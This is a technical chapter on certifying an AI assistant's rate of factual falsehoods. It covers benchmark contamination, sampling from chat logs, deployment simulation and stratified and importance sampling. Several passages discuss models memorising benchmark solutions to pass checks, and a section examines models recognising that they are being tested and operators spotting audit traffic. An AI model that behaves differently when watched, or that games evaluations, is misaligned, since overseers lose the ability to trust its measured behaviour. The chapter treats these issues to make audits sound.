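Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the problem on pure noise. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random variables and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst selected 500 variables that correlated with the label in both sets and combined them into a classifier. On the ordinary holdout, its accuracy appeared to be above 63%. Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, although its estimates could be off by up to 4 points.

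An error of 4 points may be acceptable when comparing classifiers, but it is four times the certificate's 1% limit. The Ladder's guarantee is looser still, allowing an error of up to about 17 points for 10,000 questions and 10,000 submissions, even with the best choice of margin. The second version of the Ladder relies on a bell-curve approximation that Blum and Hardt consider reasonable only if the error rate isn't too close to zero, and a rate near 1% is too close. A developer could use either method during development, but a certifier shouldn't base a 1% certificate on them.

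### Rebuilding old tests

Researchers have studied how much adaptive overfitting happens in practice by building new versions of old tests. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition tests that the field had used intensively for almost a decade. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions.

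Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Sampling error could explain only about one point of the drop. The rest had to come either from years of tuning to the old images or from the new images being harder.

Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models to check for adaptive overfitting. Later models had more opportunity to benefit from tuning, so adaptive overfitting should have made them lose more accuracy on the new images, but they lost less. Each additional percentage point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to a gain of 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 points for CIFAR-10. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

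The researchers then built three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of images, all correctly labelled. The versions differed in how often paid workers had picked their images as examples of the labels.

| How the images were chosen | Average share of workers who picked an image | Average change in accuracy from the old test |
|---|---|---|
| To match the old test | 73% | −11.8 points |
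| Picked by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Picked most often | 93% | +2.1 points |

A detail of image selection changed accuracy by 14 points. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were probably slightly harder and that adaptive overfitting is an unlikely explanation, though they can't rule out overfitting that lowers every model's score by the same amount.

Their results are encouraging for ranking models, but not for certifying them. The best CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5% on new images that the researchers had tried to make equivalent to the original test set, so its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%.

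Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did a similar experiment with language models in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, to match a popular public test called GSM8k. To check the difficulty, they asked 19 people to pick out one new problem from among four old ones. These people succeeded 22% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.1 old problems in 15 minutes and 4.4 new ones, so the new test was, if anything, slightly easier.

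Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size. Leading models, including those in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how readily each model would generate the old problems word for word, as a sign that they had been in its training data. This correlated only modestly with the drop in score. One of the most overfitted models showed little sign of having memorised the problems. It was trained using a second model that scored reasoning steps, which may have exposed it to information about the old solutions. The Llemma models' training data contained a few of the old problems, but the models' scores hardly dropped. Contamination and overfitting can therefore occur separately. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on similar problems or choosing model versions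 by their test scores may explain some of the overfitting.

"A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic" suggests that strong models did well on GSM1k, a set of new problems written to resemble those in GSM8k, because they had learned to reason, whether or not they had seen the GSM8k problems. That explanation is less reassuring for factual questions, because memorising one obscure person's birthday doesn't help a model give anyone else's, whereas learning to solve one arithmetic problem helps it solve others. Leaked answers could therefore inflate a factuality score more than a maths score.

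### Factuality tests since SimpleQA

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, the set of obscure questions on which o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini guessed at sharply different rates. It contains 4,326 questions, each with a short reference answer, so grading is quick. Its creators chose hard questions, and GPT-4o and Claude both scored below 50% at the time. They left open whether a model that improves on short answers also makes fewer errors in long ones.

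Some of the reference answers in the original SimpleQA were wrong. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) lists this among the test's shortcomings and offers a cleaned set of 1,000 questions with better instructions for the AI grader.

Wrong reference answers matter more as models improve. If 3% of a test's reference answers are wrong, an assistant that is always right will score 97% and appear to have a falsehood rate of 3%, three times the example limit. An assistant that memorised the answer key, including its errors, could score higher.

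*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a newer set of tests that keeps some questions private and averages each model's scores over the public and private parts. The average can hide leakage, because a model that scores 90% on public questions and 70% on private ones gets the same 80% as a model that scores 80% on both. The two scores should therefore be published separately.

One of the FACTS tests starts from questions that interest many users, then keeps only those that models still find difficult. This makes good models easier to tell apart, but it means the test's error rates can't be used to estimate how often models state falsehoods in real use. Suppose an assistant gets 2% of users' questions wrong. If the filter keeps the hardest 5% of questions, and these include every question the assistant gets wrong, the assistant's error rate on the test will be 40%.

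*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger test, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics including law, health and software. Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test, says on its *AA-Omniscience* page that an AI agent wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. The company has released only some of them.

Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of its test set, in October 2026. The company removed "saturated" questions, which were so easy that they didn't distinguish between current models, so most models now score lower even though they haven't got worse. Anyone tracking a model's truthfulness would have to recalculate its old scores on the remaining questions.

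Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Its "hallucination rate" of 11% is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, including refusals. These two figures imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly. Neither 11% nor 5% is an estimate of how often it misleads ordinary users, since the test leaves out the easy questions they ask.

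Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions. The correlation was 0.991, and models scored an average of 0.2 points lower on the public questions. The average difference is better evidence against leakage than the correlation, which would stay high even if every model had gained ten points from memorising public answers.

The comparison averages over 86 models, which could hide large gains by a few. A public question that many models had memorised would have looked saturated, so removing saturated questions could have removed some evidence of leakage. Private questions also can't show whether developers trained on similar material, which would raise both scores equally.

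### A test that its publisher abandoned

The best-documented case of a test losing its value is SWE-bench Verified, which consists of 500 real software problems. A model solves a problem if its code passes automatic checks. OpenAI created the test in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems from an earlier test and discarding the bad ones.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on this benchmark and urged other developers to stop too. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. Many of the automatic checks rejected correct solutions, for example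 because the code didn't use a function name that the problem never mentioned.

About 82 problems, or 16% of the whole test, are flawed. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%, so the leading models had little room left to improve by solving sound problems. Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included a detail that appears in the software's release notes but isn't spelled out in the problem.

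OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to test what they had memorized. All three reproduced parts of the official solutions or problem descriptions. This is strong evidence of contamination, although it doesn't show how many points each model gained. The flaws made the contamination worse, because a model that had memorized the official solution could pass checks that a different but equally good solution would fail.

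Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the test "Flawed". OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later audited it and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were also broken. Expert review before publication evidently doesn't guarantee a sound answer key.

### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy | What it protects against | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden questions | Leakage through publication | Choosing models by score, training on similar questions, drift |
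| Limited queries or feedback | Much of the gain from choosing by score | Leakage, training on similar questions, drift |
| Single-use questions | Leakage and choosing by score | Training on similar questions, drift |
| Fresh questions from current use each round | Leakage, choosing by score and drift up to the date of the sample | Changes after the audit |

An auditor usually has to send hidden questions to the developer's servers to get answers, so the questions don't stay completely hidden. Zhang and colleagues faced this problem with GSM1k. They believed that companies typically don't train on questions sent this way, but held back a few extra problems in case the others leaked. They also committed to publishing the test by June 2025, or earlier if models mastered it, so that outsiders could inspect it.

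Some maths tests create single-use questions by putting new numbers into a template. Zhang and colleagues object that this covers only a tiny part of the possible problems. Templates work even less well for factual questions, because someone has to look up the new answer each time one person's name replaces another's.

Reusing questions saves little money in an open-ended audit. Checkers spend most of their time on what the assistant wrote, and a stored answer to the question won't cover all the other claims in a long response. Auditors can therefore afford to draw fresh questions from current use, which also reduces the benefit of training on similar questions. If the questions are a random sample of what people ask, a developer that trains on similar ones is improving the product.

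The developer should fix the model's configuration before the certifier draws the sample of questions. The model then can't depend on those questions, so the ordinary upper bound is valid. If the model fails, the developer can study its mistakes, but the next attempt needs a new sample and its own share of the permitted risk of false certification.

Used questions can go into a public practice set for comparing versions during development. A certifier who wants to measure how much publication inflates scores can draw one large pool of questions, split it at random, publish half and keep the rest hidden for several years. Recht and colleagues knew of no such split for the image tests they rebuilt. Random splitting makes the two halves equally hard on average, so a later gap in scores larger than sampling error would point to publication as the cause. Detecting a drop in the apparent falsehood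 rate from 1% to 0.5% would take several thousand questions in each half.

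## Sampling questions from real use

An auditor who wants fresh questions from current use has to draw them from some record of that use. The list or stream she draws from is called the *sampling frame*. For a chatbot, it is usually the operator's conversation logs, minus whatever the operator can't or won't include. Responses outside the frame can't be selected, so even a very large sample gives no direct evidence about them.

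### What the logs leave out

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the sampling frame OpenAI uses for its own research in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from other companies' products that run on OpenAI's models.

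Any of these exclusions could change the falsehood rate. People who opt out of sharing their data may ask more about their health or their debts. Business users often ask about long documents, which an assistant can misquote. An assistant may also misread a photo of a medicine label and give the wrong dose, an error that can't appear in a text-only sample.

If the frame covers a share *w* of the traffic, then:

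> overall rate = w × (rate inside the frame) + (1 − w) × (rate outside it)

Suppose the frame covers 60% of an assistant's traffic and the rate inside it is 0.5%. The overall rate is below 1% only if the rate outside the frame is below 1.75%, and the sample provides no evidence about that rate. A certifier without other evidence about that traffic should limit the certificate to the traffic she sampled from, such as "text conversations of consumers who share their data".

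Languages can also drop out of the audit later, during checking. If an auditor discards Tamil conversations because nobody on the team reads Tamil, the certificate doesn't cover them. Keeping them adds only a little information about Tamil, since a language with 1% of the traffic supplies about 10 responses in a sample of 1,000.

When conversations vary in length, sampling conversations can give a different falsehood rate from sampling responses. Suppose 90% of conversations contain one response, with a falsehood rate of 0.5%, and the other 10% contain 31 responses each, with a rate of 2%. An auditor who picks conversations at random and checks the last response in each will find a rate of about 0.65%. But the rate across all responses is about 1.7%, because most responses are in the long conversations. The example certificate is about responses, so the auditor should sample responses directly.

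It is also safer to spread the sample over the whole period that the certificate names, because an audit that samples a single week could catch an unusually good one. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour and found that their rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this variation.

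### What OpenAI found on ChatGPT traffic

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) contains one of the few published measurements of falsehoods on something close to real use. OpenAI took prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations, had four models answer them with web search available, and used an AI grader, also with web access, to find major and minor factual errors. OpenAI reported these results:

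| Model | False claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The last column shows that gpt-5-thinking made slightly more correct claims per response than GPT-4o, which helps to rule out that it lowered its error rate by saying much less or by padding its answers with dozens of obvious truths.

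The figures imply that gpt-5-thinking made, on average, about one false claim per three responses. If those claims had occurred independently, roughly 29% of its responses would have contained at least one. Only 4.8% contained a major error, so most of the errors were minor or several fell in the same response. The response-level rate therefore depends heavily on how the grader separates major errors from minor ones, just as the example certificate depends on its definition of "material".

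Taken at face value, the lowest measured rate among the four models was nearly five times the certificate's limit. But people who independently judged the claims agreed with the grader only 75% of the time, and the section on AI graders explains how much that could change such a rate. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. It didn't state how many responses it had graded, so an outsider can't calculate an upper bound on the rate.

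The newest comparable figures appear to be from December 2025. In its card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI again used representative prompts and found that GPT-5.2 Thinking did as well as its predecessors or slightly better. In the launch announcement, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking gave 30% fewer responses with errors than GPT-5.1 Thinking, with search enabled and reasoning effort at its maximum. Most users don't run the model with those settings, so the 30% reduction may not apply to the responses they get.

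Aigazine, a news site, gives the card's figures as 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of responses for GPT-5.2 Thinking, and 1.1% and 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking. The August card gave 4.5% and 4.8% for GPT-5 Thinking. If Aigazine copied the figures correctly, GPT-5 Thinking's claim-level rate fell by three quarters between the two cards while its response-level rate rose by half. The cause is more likely a change in the prompts, the grader or the settings than in the model's truthfulness. Figures from different cards can therefore show a trend only if OpenAI measured them the same way.

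### Conversations that users flagged

OpenAI's more recent cards report a different test. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI collected conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, then had newer models answer the same prompts. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the test and warns that its error rates should be much higher than those in real use.

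OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the versions released that August, adds two sets, one of prompts that call for many facts and one of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. A 60% reduction could take a model from 10% to 4% or from 2% to 0.8%, and only the second result would be under the certificate's limit. OpenAI says that none of the three sets measures how common errors are in production.

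Flagged conversations can also exaggerate how much a new model has improved. Suppose an old model and a new one each answer 2% of all questions falsely, but their errors are unrelated. Users flag some of the old model's errors. When asked those questions again, the old model repeats its error half the time, while the new model is wrong about 2% of the time. The new model looks 25 times better, though users would see as many falsehoods as before. OpenAI's sets come from its prior models, so this effect could somewhat exaggerate the improvement in its comparisons.

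Users also can't flag errors they don't notice, so a flagged set contains few of the most convincing falsehoods. Developers can still use it to confirm that a known mistake has been fixed.

### Simulating a release with past conversations

Before a model is public, there are no real responses to sample. OpenAI's remedy is *deployment simulation*, which it used for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026:

1. Sample past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 uniformly, leaving out those with images and those of users who don't share their data.
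2. Remove the last response from each and have GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one.
3. Have an AI grader label the new responses.
4. Use the share with a given label as the forecast for real use.

The simulation predicted, for example, that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of the model's responses would violate the harassment policy.

To test the method, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 rewrite responses in its own past conversations and compared the results with GPT-5.5's real record. For policy violations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 in either direction. With an error of that size, a simulated rate of 0.83% could correspond to a real rate of 1%, so a certifier would need the simulation's upper bound to be below 0.83%. Even that margin isn't safe, because half of the categories had errors at least as large as the median.

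That test also shows only how well the simulation reproduces a model whose record is already known. Forecasting a new model is harder. Williams and colleagues tried it for GPT-5.4, fixing their forecasts after the model's release but before they looked at the real outcomes. Of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least half, the simulation predicted 8 more closely than a forecast of no change did. Across all 20 kinds it was closer for only 11, and on the study's main statistical measure it did no better on average.

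The tracked category closest to stating falsehoods is "fabricated facts". The simulation forecast 127 cases per 100,000 responses, and the real figure was 322. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have given a closer forecast of 268. If a real rate exceeded a forecast of 0.4% by the same factor, it would be just above the certificate's limit. The category is also much narrower than falsehoods in general, because it counts only cases where the model's reasoning indicates that the information isn't true. A wrong date doesn't count if nothing in the reasoning indicates that it's wrong. OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-5.6 card that its grader for this category has lower precision than others, and it gives a median error of 1.5 for the group of misaligned behaviours that includes this category.

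Measuring ordinary falsehoods this way would raise problems that measuring policy violations mostly doesn't. A grader can usually recognise harassment from the conversation alone, but whether a claim is true may depend on the date. If someone asked in March who led a company and the new model answers in July, the auditor has to decide whether to check the answer against March's facts or July's. She could tell the model to treat the question as new and use July's facts, but then "last week" in the user's message would refer to a different week.

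Web search makes this worse. For coding tasks, Williams and colleagues had another AI model imitate the output of the tools that the tested model called. When the imitating model had enough background material, a detector picked the imitation as the real one 49.5% of the time. But a realistic imitation of a search result can contain a false fact, and the audit would count it as the assistant's error if the assistant repeated it. A falsehood audit would need live search or saved copies of the real pages.

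The earlier turns of each conversation also contain the old model's answers. If GPT-5.5 gave a wrong birthplace, GPT-5.6 might repeat it, even though it would have given the right one itself. The audit also misses errors that the new model would make by building on its own earlier mistakes. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues gained little by simulating several turns, but they weren't measuring factual errors in general.

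Williams and colleagues traced their largest errors mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to reduce. If the simulated environment had matched the real one exactly, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. A certifier could use a simulation to decide whether a new model is ready for a full audit, then base the certificate on responses that users received after release.

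### Outsiders who write their own questions

Most outsiders have no access to the logs, so they write questions and put them to the public versions of the assistants.

The largest such audit of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, a figure that includes missing or misleading sources. Those sourcing problems affected 31% of the answers, and major accuracy problems affected 20%.

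The 20% figure is the closest to a falsehood rate, but it applies to news questions that the broadcasters chose. News changes quickly, so an answer that was right last month may now be wrong. If news made up 5% of an assistant's traffic and 20% of those answers were materially false, they would add 1 percentage point to the overall rate. If news made up 1%, they would add only 0.2 points. The audit can't show which share is more realistic, because it didn't measure what people ask. In the BBC's first study, earlier in 2025, the questions also told the assistants to use BBC sources where possible, which few ordinary users do.

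NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, runs an even more selective test. In its August 2025 audit, it took ten false claims circulating online and put each to ten chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false claim 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier.

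Part of that rise came from fewer refusals. The chatbots declined to answer 31% of the prompts in 2024 and answered all of them in 2025. As a share of answers given, repetition rose from about 26% to 35%, a substantial increase but far less than a doubling.

NewsGuard's rate would be a poor estimate of how often chatbots state falsehoods in everyday use, even with thousands of prompts, because every question concerns a known falsehood and two thirds of them push the chatbot towards it. Each chatbot also gets only 30 prompts. A chatbot that repeats a false claim in three of them has a measured rate of 10%, with a 95% upper bound of about 24%. That bound treats the prompts as independent, but three versions of one claim are not, so the uncertainty is larger.

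These audits show that assistants fail in ways their developers may not report, and the auditors don't need anyone's permission. They support claims such as "this assistant often repeats current propaganda when a user asks it to", a failure that a certificate based on average use could easily miss.

### Public chat logs and reweighting

WildChat is a public dataset of a million real conversations from people who had free access to ChatGPT between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. An outsider can have any model write new responses to these conversations, as in deployment simulation, and can compare models from companies that would not share logs with each other.

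Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested this on five OpenAI models, using about 100,000 WildChat conversations. Their forecasts rose and fell with the real rates, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11 of those rates. That is informative when some misbehaviours are thousands of times more common than others, but nearly useless for a certificate, because if the measured rate were 1%, the real rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 11%.

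The forecasts were much worse for six categories, including fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty, that Sheahan and Carroll associate with longer tasks and tool use. WildChat is mostly short chat. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. It is also old enough that many questions about current events now have different answers, and any developer could have trained on it.

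*Reweighting* can correct for a known difference between the questions sampled and those in use. The auditor weights each response by its topic's share of real use divided by that topic's share of the sample. For example, if 2% of the questions in a sample from the general public concern medicines, compared with half of those at the pharmacy described earlier, each medicine question gets a weight of 25 and every other question a weight of about 0.51.

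This has a cost in precision. A common approximation for the number of equally weighted responses that would be as informative is:

> effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For 1,000 responses in the pharmacy example, this gives about 78, because the result depends mostly on 20 questions about medicines. Even if none of the 78 contained a falsehood, the upper bound would be 3.8%. Drawing more medicine questions in the first place would take far less work, as the next section explains.

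Reweighting also assumes that questions on the same topic are equally hard inside and outside the sample. If users who opt out ask about rarer diseases than users who don't, matching the share of health questions won't remove the difference. An operator can help by publishing the mix of topics, languages and conversation lengths in the excluded traffic without revealing anyone's messages.

### Whether a model can recognise the audit

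A model might answer differently if it can tell that someone is testing it. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read transcripts and judge whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. It often recognized the tests by their exam-style formatting. In many of the real conversations it mistook for tests, users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

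That measures what the model can detect when asked, not what it considers while answering. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned how it might be graded or monitored in 0.12% of real conversations. The figure was around 1% on two question-answering tests and 76% on tests designed to elicit cheating.

None of this shows whether models are more or less truthful under test. A model that recognises an exam might check its facts more carefully, or it might guess more because exams reward guessing. The certifier can check for this problem by mixing audit questions with real ones and asking a model to separate them. If the model does no better than chance, the wording probably doesn't reveal which questions come from the audit.

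The operator may recognise the audit even if the model can't. A new account that sends 2,000 factual questions in an afternoon is easy to spot, and an operator could route its questions to a slower, more careful configuration. The surest protection is to sample responses that users have already received, because nobody knew when the model generated them which ones an auditor would choose.

### Giving a certifier access to private logs

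That protection depends on the certifier's access to the logs. An operator that picks the sample itself could leave out embarrassing conversations, but giving the certifier the whole log would expose millions of people's private questions.

The operator could instead give the certifier a numbered list of all eligible responses, with a cryptographic fingerprint of each one in place of its text. A fingerprint is a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the text. The certifier then draws random numbers, and the operator has to produce the responses with those numbers and no others. If it can't produce one, the certifier counts it as a material falsehood, as she would any response that her checkers couldn't resolve. The checkers can work on the operator's computers and take away only their verdicts.

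Before the checkers see a conversation, software should remove details that identify the user, as OpenAI's software did for its research. It has to leave in the names of public figures, because without them nobody can check a claim about, for example, when a politician resigned. Checkers also need a private way to look things up, because pasting a user's question into an ordinary search engine sends it to another company.

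Asking users for permission after sampling would include some who normally opt out, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse. For conversations that nobody is allowed to read, an AI grader running inside the operator's systems could report a single count of falsehoods, if the users' privacy terms allow it. The certifier would have to estimate the grader's error rates on conversations that people can read and assume the same rates apply to the rest.

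## Sampling by domain and searching for rare, serious errors

A simple random sample of the logs gives every response the same chance of being checked, so the auditor spends most of her time on the most common topics. If 5% of an assistant's traffic concerns health, law or finance, a sample of 1,000 responses contains only about 50 on those subjects, where a false answer can do the most damage. The auditor can instead decide in advance how many responses to draw from each domain, or check risky-looking responses more often than the rest. Either method makes the sample unrepresentative of the traffic, so she has to reweight the results when she calculates the overall rate.

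### Giving each domain its own sample

In *stratified sampling*, the auditor sorts all the traffic into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. Suppose stratum *h* has a share *Wₕ* of the traffic and a true rate *pₕ*, and she finds material falsehoods in a share *rₕ* of the *nₕ* responses she checks there. Then:

> estimated overall rate = W₁r₁ + W₂r₂ + W₃r₃ + …
>
> variance = W₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + W₂²p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ + W₃²p₃(1 − p₃)/n₃ + …

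An AI classifier can sort the questions into domains. Its mistakes don't bias the overall rate if the auditor takes the traffic shares from the same classifier, because a medical question labelled "everyday" counts as part of the everyday stratum. The mistakes do affect claims about a single domain, since a certificate for "health questions" would cover only the questions that the classifier labels that way.

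For a fixed total of *n* checks, the variance is smallest under a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, now called *Neyman allocation*:

> nₕ is proportional to Wₕ × √(pₕ(1 − pₕ))

The auditor assigns more checks to strata with more traffic or more variable results. When errors are rare, results vary more in strata with higher falsehood rates. The auditor doesn't know the true rates, so she uses estimates from a pilot study or an earlier audit. The table shows how this rule divides 2,000 checks among the strata.

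| Domain | Share of traffic | Expected rate | Checks in proportion to traffic | Checks under Neyman allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 70% | 0.3% | 1,400 | 1,168 |
| Professional and news | 25% | 0.8% | 500 | 680 |
| Health, law and finance | 5% | 1.0% | 100 | 152 |

The expected overall rate is 0.46%. Neyman allocation assigns about 8% of the checks to health, only slightly more than its share of traffic. If a health answer takes four times as long to check as the others, the best share for health falls to about 4%, because the rule then divides by the square root of the checking time.

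Stratifying improves precision very little here. The standard error is 0.147 percentage points under Neyman allocation and 0.151 in a plain random sample, which would need about 130 more checks to match the stratified one. Stratifying helps much more when error rates differ greatly between strata, and here the highest rate is only about three times the lowest.

The advantage of sampling in proportion to traffic is that the ordinary pass rule still works. Hoeffding proved in 1956 that when the rate varies between strata, an unusually low count of failures is no more likely than if every response had the average rate. The auditor can therefore divide the 1,941 checks among the three domains in proportion to their traffic and still pass the assistant on 12 or fewer bad responses. With any other allocation, the responses carry unequal weights, so the exact bound no longer applies to the total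 count.

### What an overall rate can hide

The last domain, which covers health, law and finance, has so little traffic that it barely affects the overall rate. If the other two domains stay at their expected rates, almost 12% of the answers in this domain could be materially false before the overall rate reached 1%, and the example certificate would still be accurate.

A certifier who wants to rule this out needs a separate test for the domain. The 152 checks from Neyman allocation can't support a 1% limit there, because even if all are clean, the upper bound is about 2%. The domain needs at least 299 clean checks. Enlarging the whole sample until the domain's 8% share reached 299 would take about 3,900 checks. It takes fewer checks to draw the 1,941 in proportion to traffic, which puts 97 in the domain, and then add 202 from that domain alone. All 299 count towards the domain's test, but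 only the original 97 of them count towards the overall test, so both tests stay exact.

More checks wouldn't help the assistant in the table, though, because its expected rate for health, law and finance is exactly 1%. It has only a 5% chance of passing a 1% test there, whatever the sample size, so the developer has to reduce the rate first.

Requiring every domain to pass is much stricter than limiting the average. The assistant in the table has about an 88% chance of passing a single 1,941-check audit of all its traffic, but only about a 1% chance of passing one in each of the three domains. Even an assistant with a rate of 0.5% in every domain would pass all three only 55% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 2,900 checks per domain, or 8,700 in total. At half an hour per check, that is about 4,350 hours of work, compared with 970 for the single audit.

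A certifier who can't afford this could set a looser limit for the sensitive domain and print both:

> At most 1% of this assistant's responses, and at most 3% of those about health, law or finance, contain a material falsehood, each at 95% confidence.

To pass under the second limit, a domain must have no more than 4 bad responses in 303 checks. A domain with a true rate of 1% passes 81% of the time. A 3% rate may still be too high for medical advice. The limit is looser because the certifier can check only a limited number of responses, not because health errors matter less. It still excludes the assistant that is wrong 12% of the time.

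### Oversampling the responses that look risky

Some falsehoods are both rarer and more serious than the ones the example certificate counts. Suppose an assistant gives a severely false answer, such as a dangerous dose, once in 10,000 responses. According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), measuring a failure rate of about 1 in 10ʳ to within 10% takes about 10ʳ⁺² plain samples, which for this assistant means checking about a million responses.

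Suppose 1 in 10,000 responses contains a severe falsehood, and a risk model, a program that predicts which responses are likely to be severely wrong, marks 1% of all responses. If the marked responses include 80% of the severe falsehoods, the rate among them is 0.8%. An auditor who checks 1,000 marked responses should find about 8 severe falsehoods, while a plain sample of 1,000 would contain 0.1 on average.

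To turn such a sample into an overall rate, she divides each severe falsehood by the probability that her procedure would select that response:

> estimated rate = (1/N) × (sum of 1/πᵢ over the severe falsehoods found)

Here *N* is the number of responses in the log and *πᵢ* is the probability of selecting response *i*. This is *inverse-probability weighting*, and monetary-unit sampling applies the same idea to dollars. In a log of ten million responses, 100,000 are marked. If auditors check 1,000 marked and 1,000 unmarked responses, each marked response has a 1 in 100 chance of selection and each unmarked one has a 1 in 9,900 chance. Each severe falsehood found among the marked responses therefore represents 100 in the log, and each one found among the unmarked responses represents 9,900.

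The log contains about 1,000 severe falsehoods, 800 marked and 200 unmarked. About 98% of the time, the auditor finds none in the unmarked sample. If she finds the expected 8 in the marked sample, she estimates a total of 800, which is too low. In nearly all the remaining cases, she finds one unmarked falsehood, which raises the estimate to 10,700. Over many repeated audits, the estimates would average about 1,000, the correct total.

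Statisticians call the general method *importance sampling*. The auditor draws from a distribution *Q* that favours failures and gives each result the weight *P*/*Q*, the response's probability in real traffic divided by its probability in her sample. For rare events, the variance is approximately:

> p × (average weight of the severe falsehoods) / n

In a plain sample every weight is 1, so oversampling reduces the variance only if the severe falsehoods' average weight is below 1. A few falsehoods with very large weights can cancel the benefit of many with small ones. The table shows four ways of dividing 2,000 checks. Its last column assumes that the unmarked checks are all clean.

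| Marked / unmarked checks | Severe falsehoods expected | Variance compared with a plain sample | 95% bound on the unmarked traffic's contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 1,980 (as in a plain sample) | 0.2 | 1 | 0.15% |
| 334 / 1,666 (Neyman allocation) | 2.7 | 0.29 | 0.18% |
| 1,000 / 1,000 | 8.0 | 0.41 | 0.30% |
| 1,800 / 200 | 14.4 | 2.0 | 1.5% |

Concentrating the checks on marked traffic finds more of the severe falsehoods, but past a certain point it makes the estimated rate less precise. In the last row, each falsehood found in unmarked traffic has a weight of 9.9, and the variance is twice that of a plain sample. The allocation that gives the most precise estimate puts only a sixth of the checks in marked traffic.

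Any oversampling raises the upper bound, because it leaves fewer checks for the other 99% of the traffic. To show that the unmarked traffic contributes less than one severe falsehood per 10,000 responses, the auditor would need to check almost 30,000 unmarked responses and find no severe falsehoods. That is nearly as many checks as a plain audit of all the traffic would need.

The ordinary error bar doesn't show this problem. If she checks 1,000 responses of each kind and finds 8 severe falsehoods in the marked sample and none in the unmarked sample, the bell-curve formula takes the unmarked rate to be zero and gives an upper bound of about 0.013% on the overall rate. If the unmarked rate were really 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 would still contain no severe falsehoods 37% of the time, and the bound would be about an eighth of the true overall rate.

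She could get a tighter bound if she knew that the risk model catches 80% of severe falsehoods. But to measure that share, she would have to find severe falsehoods the model misses, and finding ten would take about 500,000 checks of unmarked outputs. The developer may have tested the model on known errors, but those are probably easier to spot than errors nobody has noticed.

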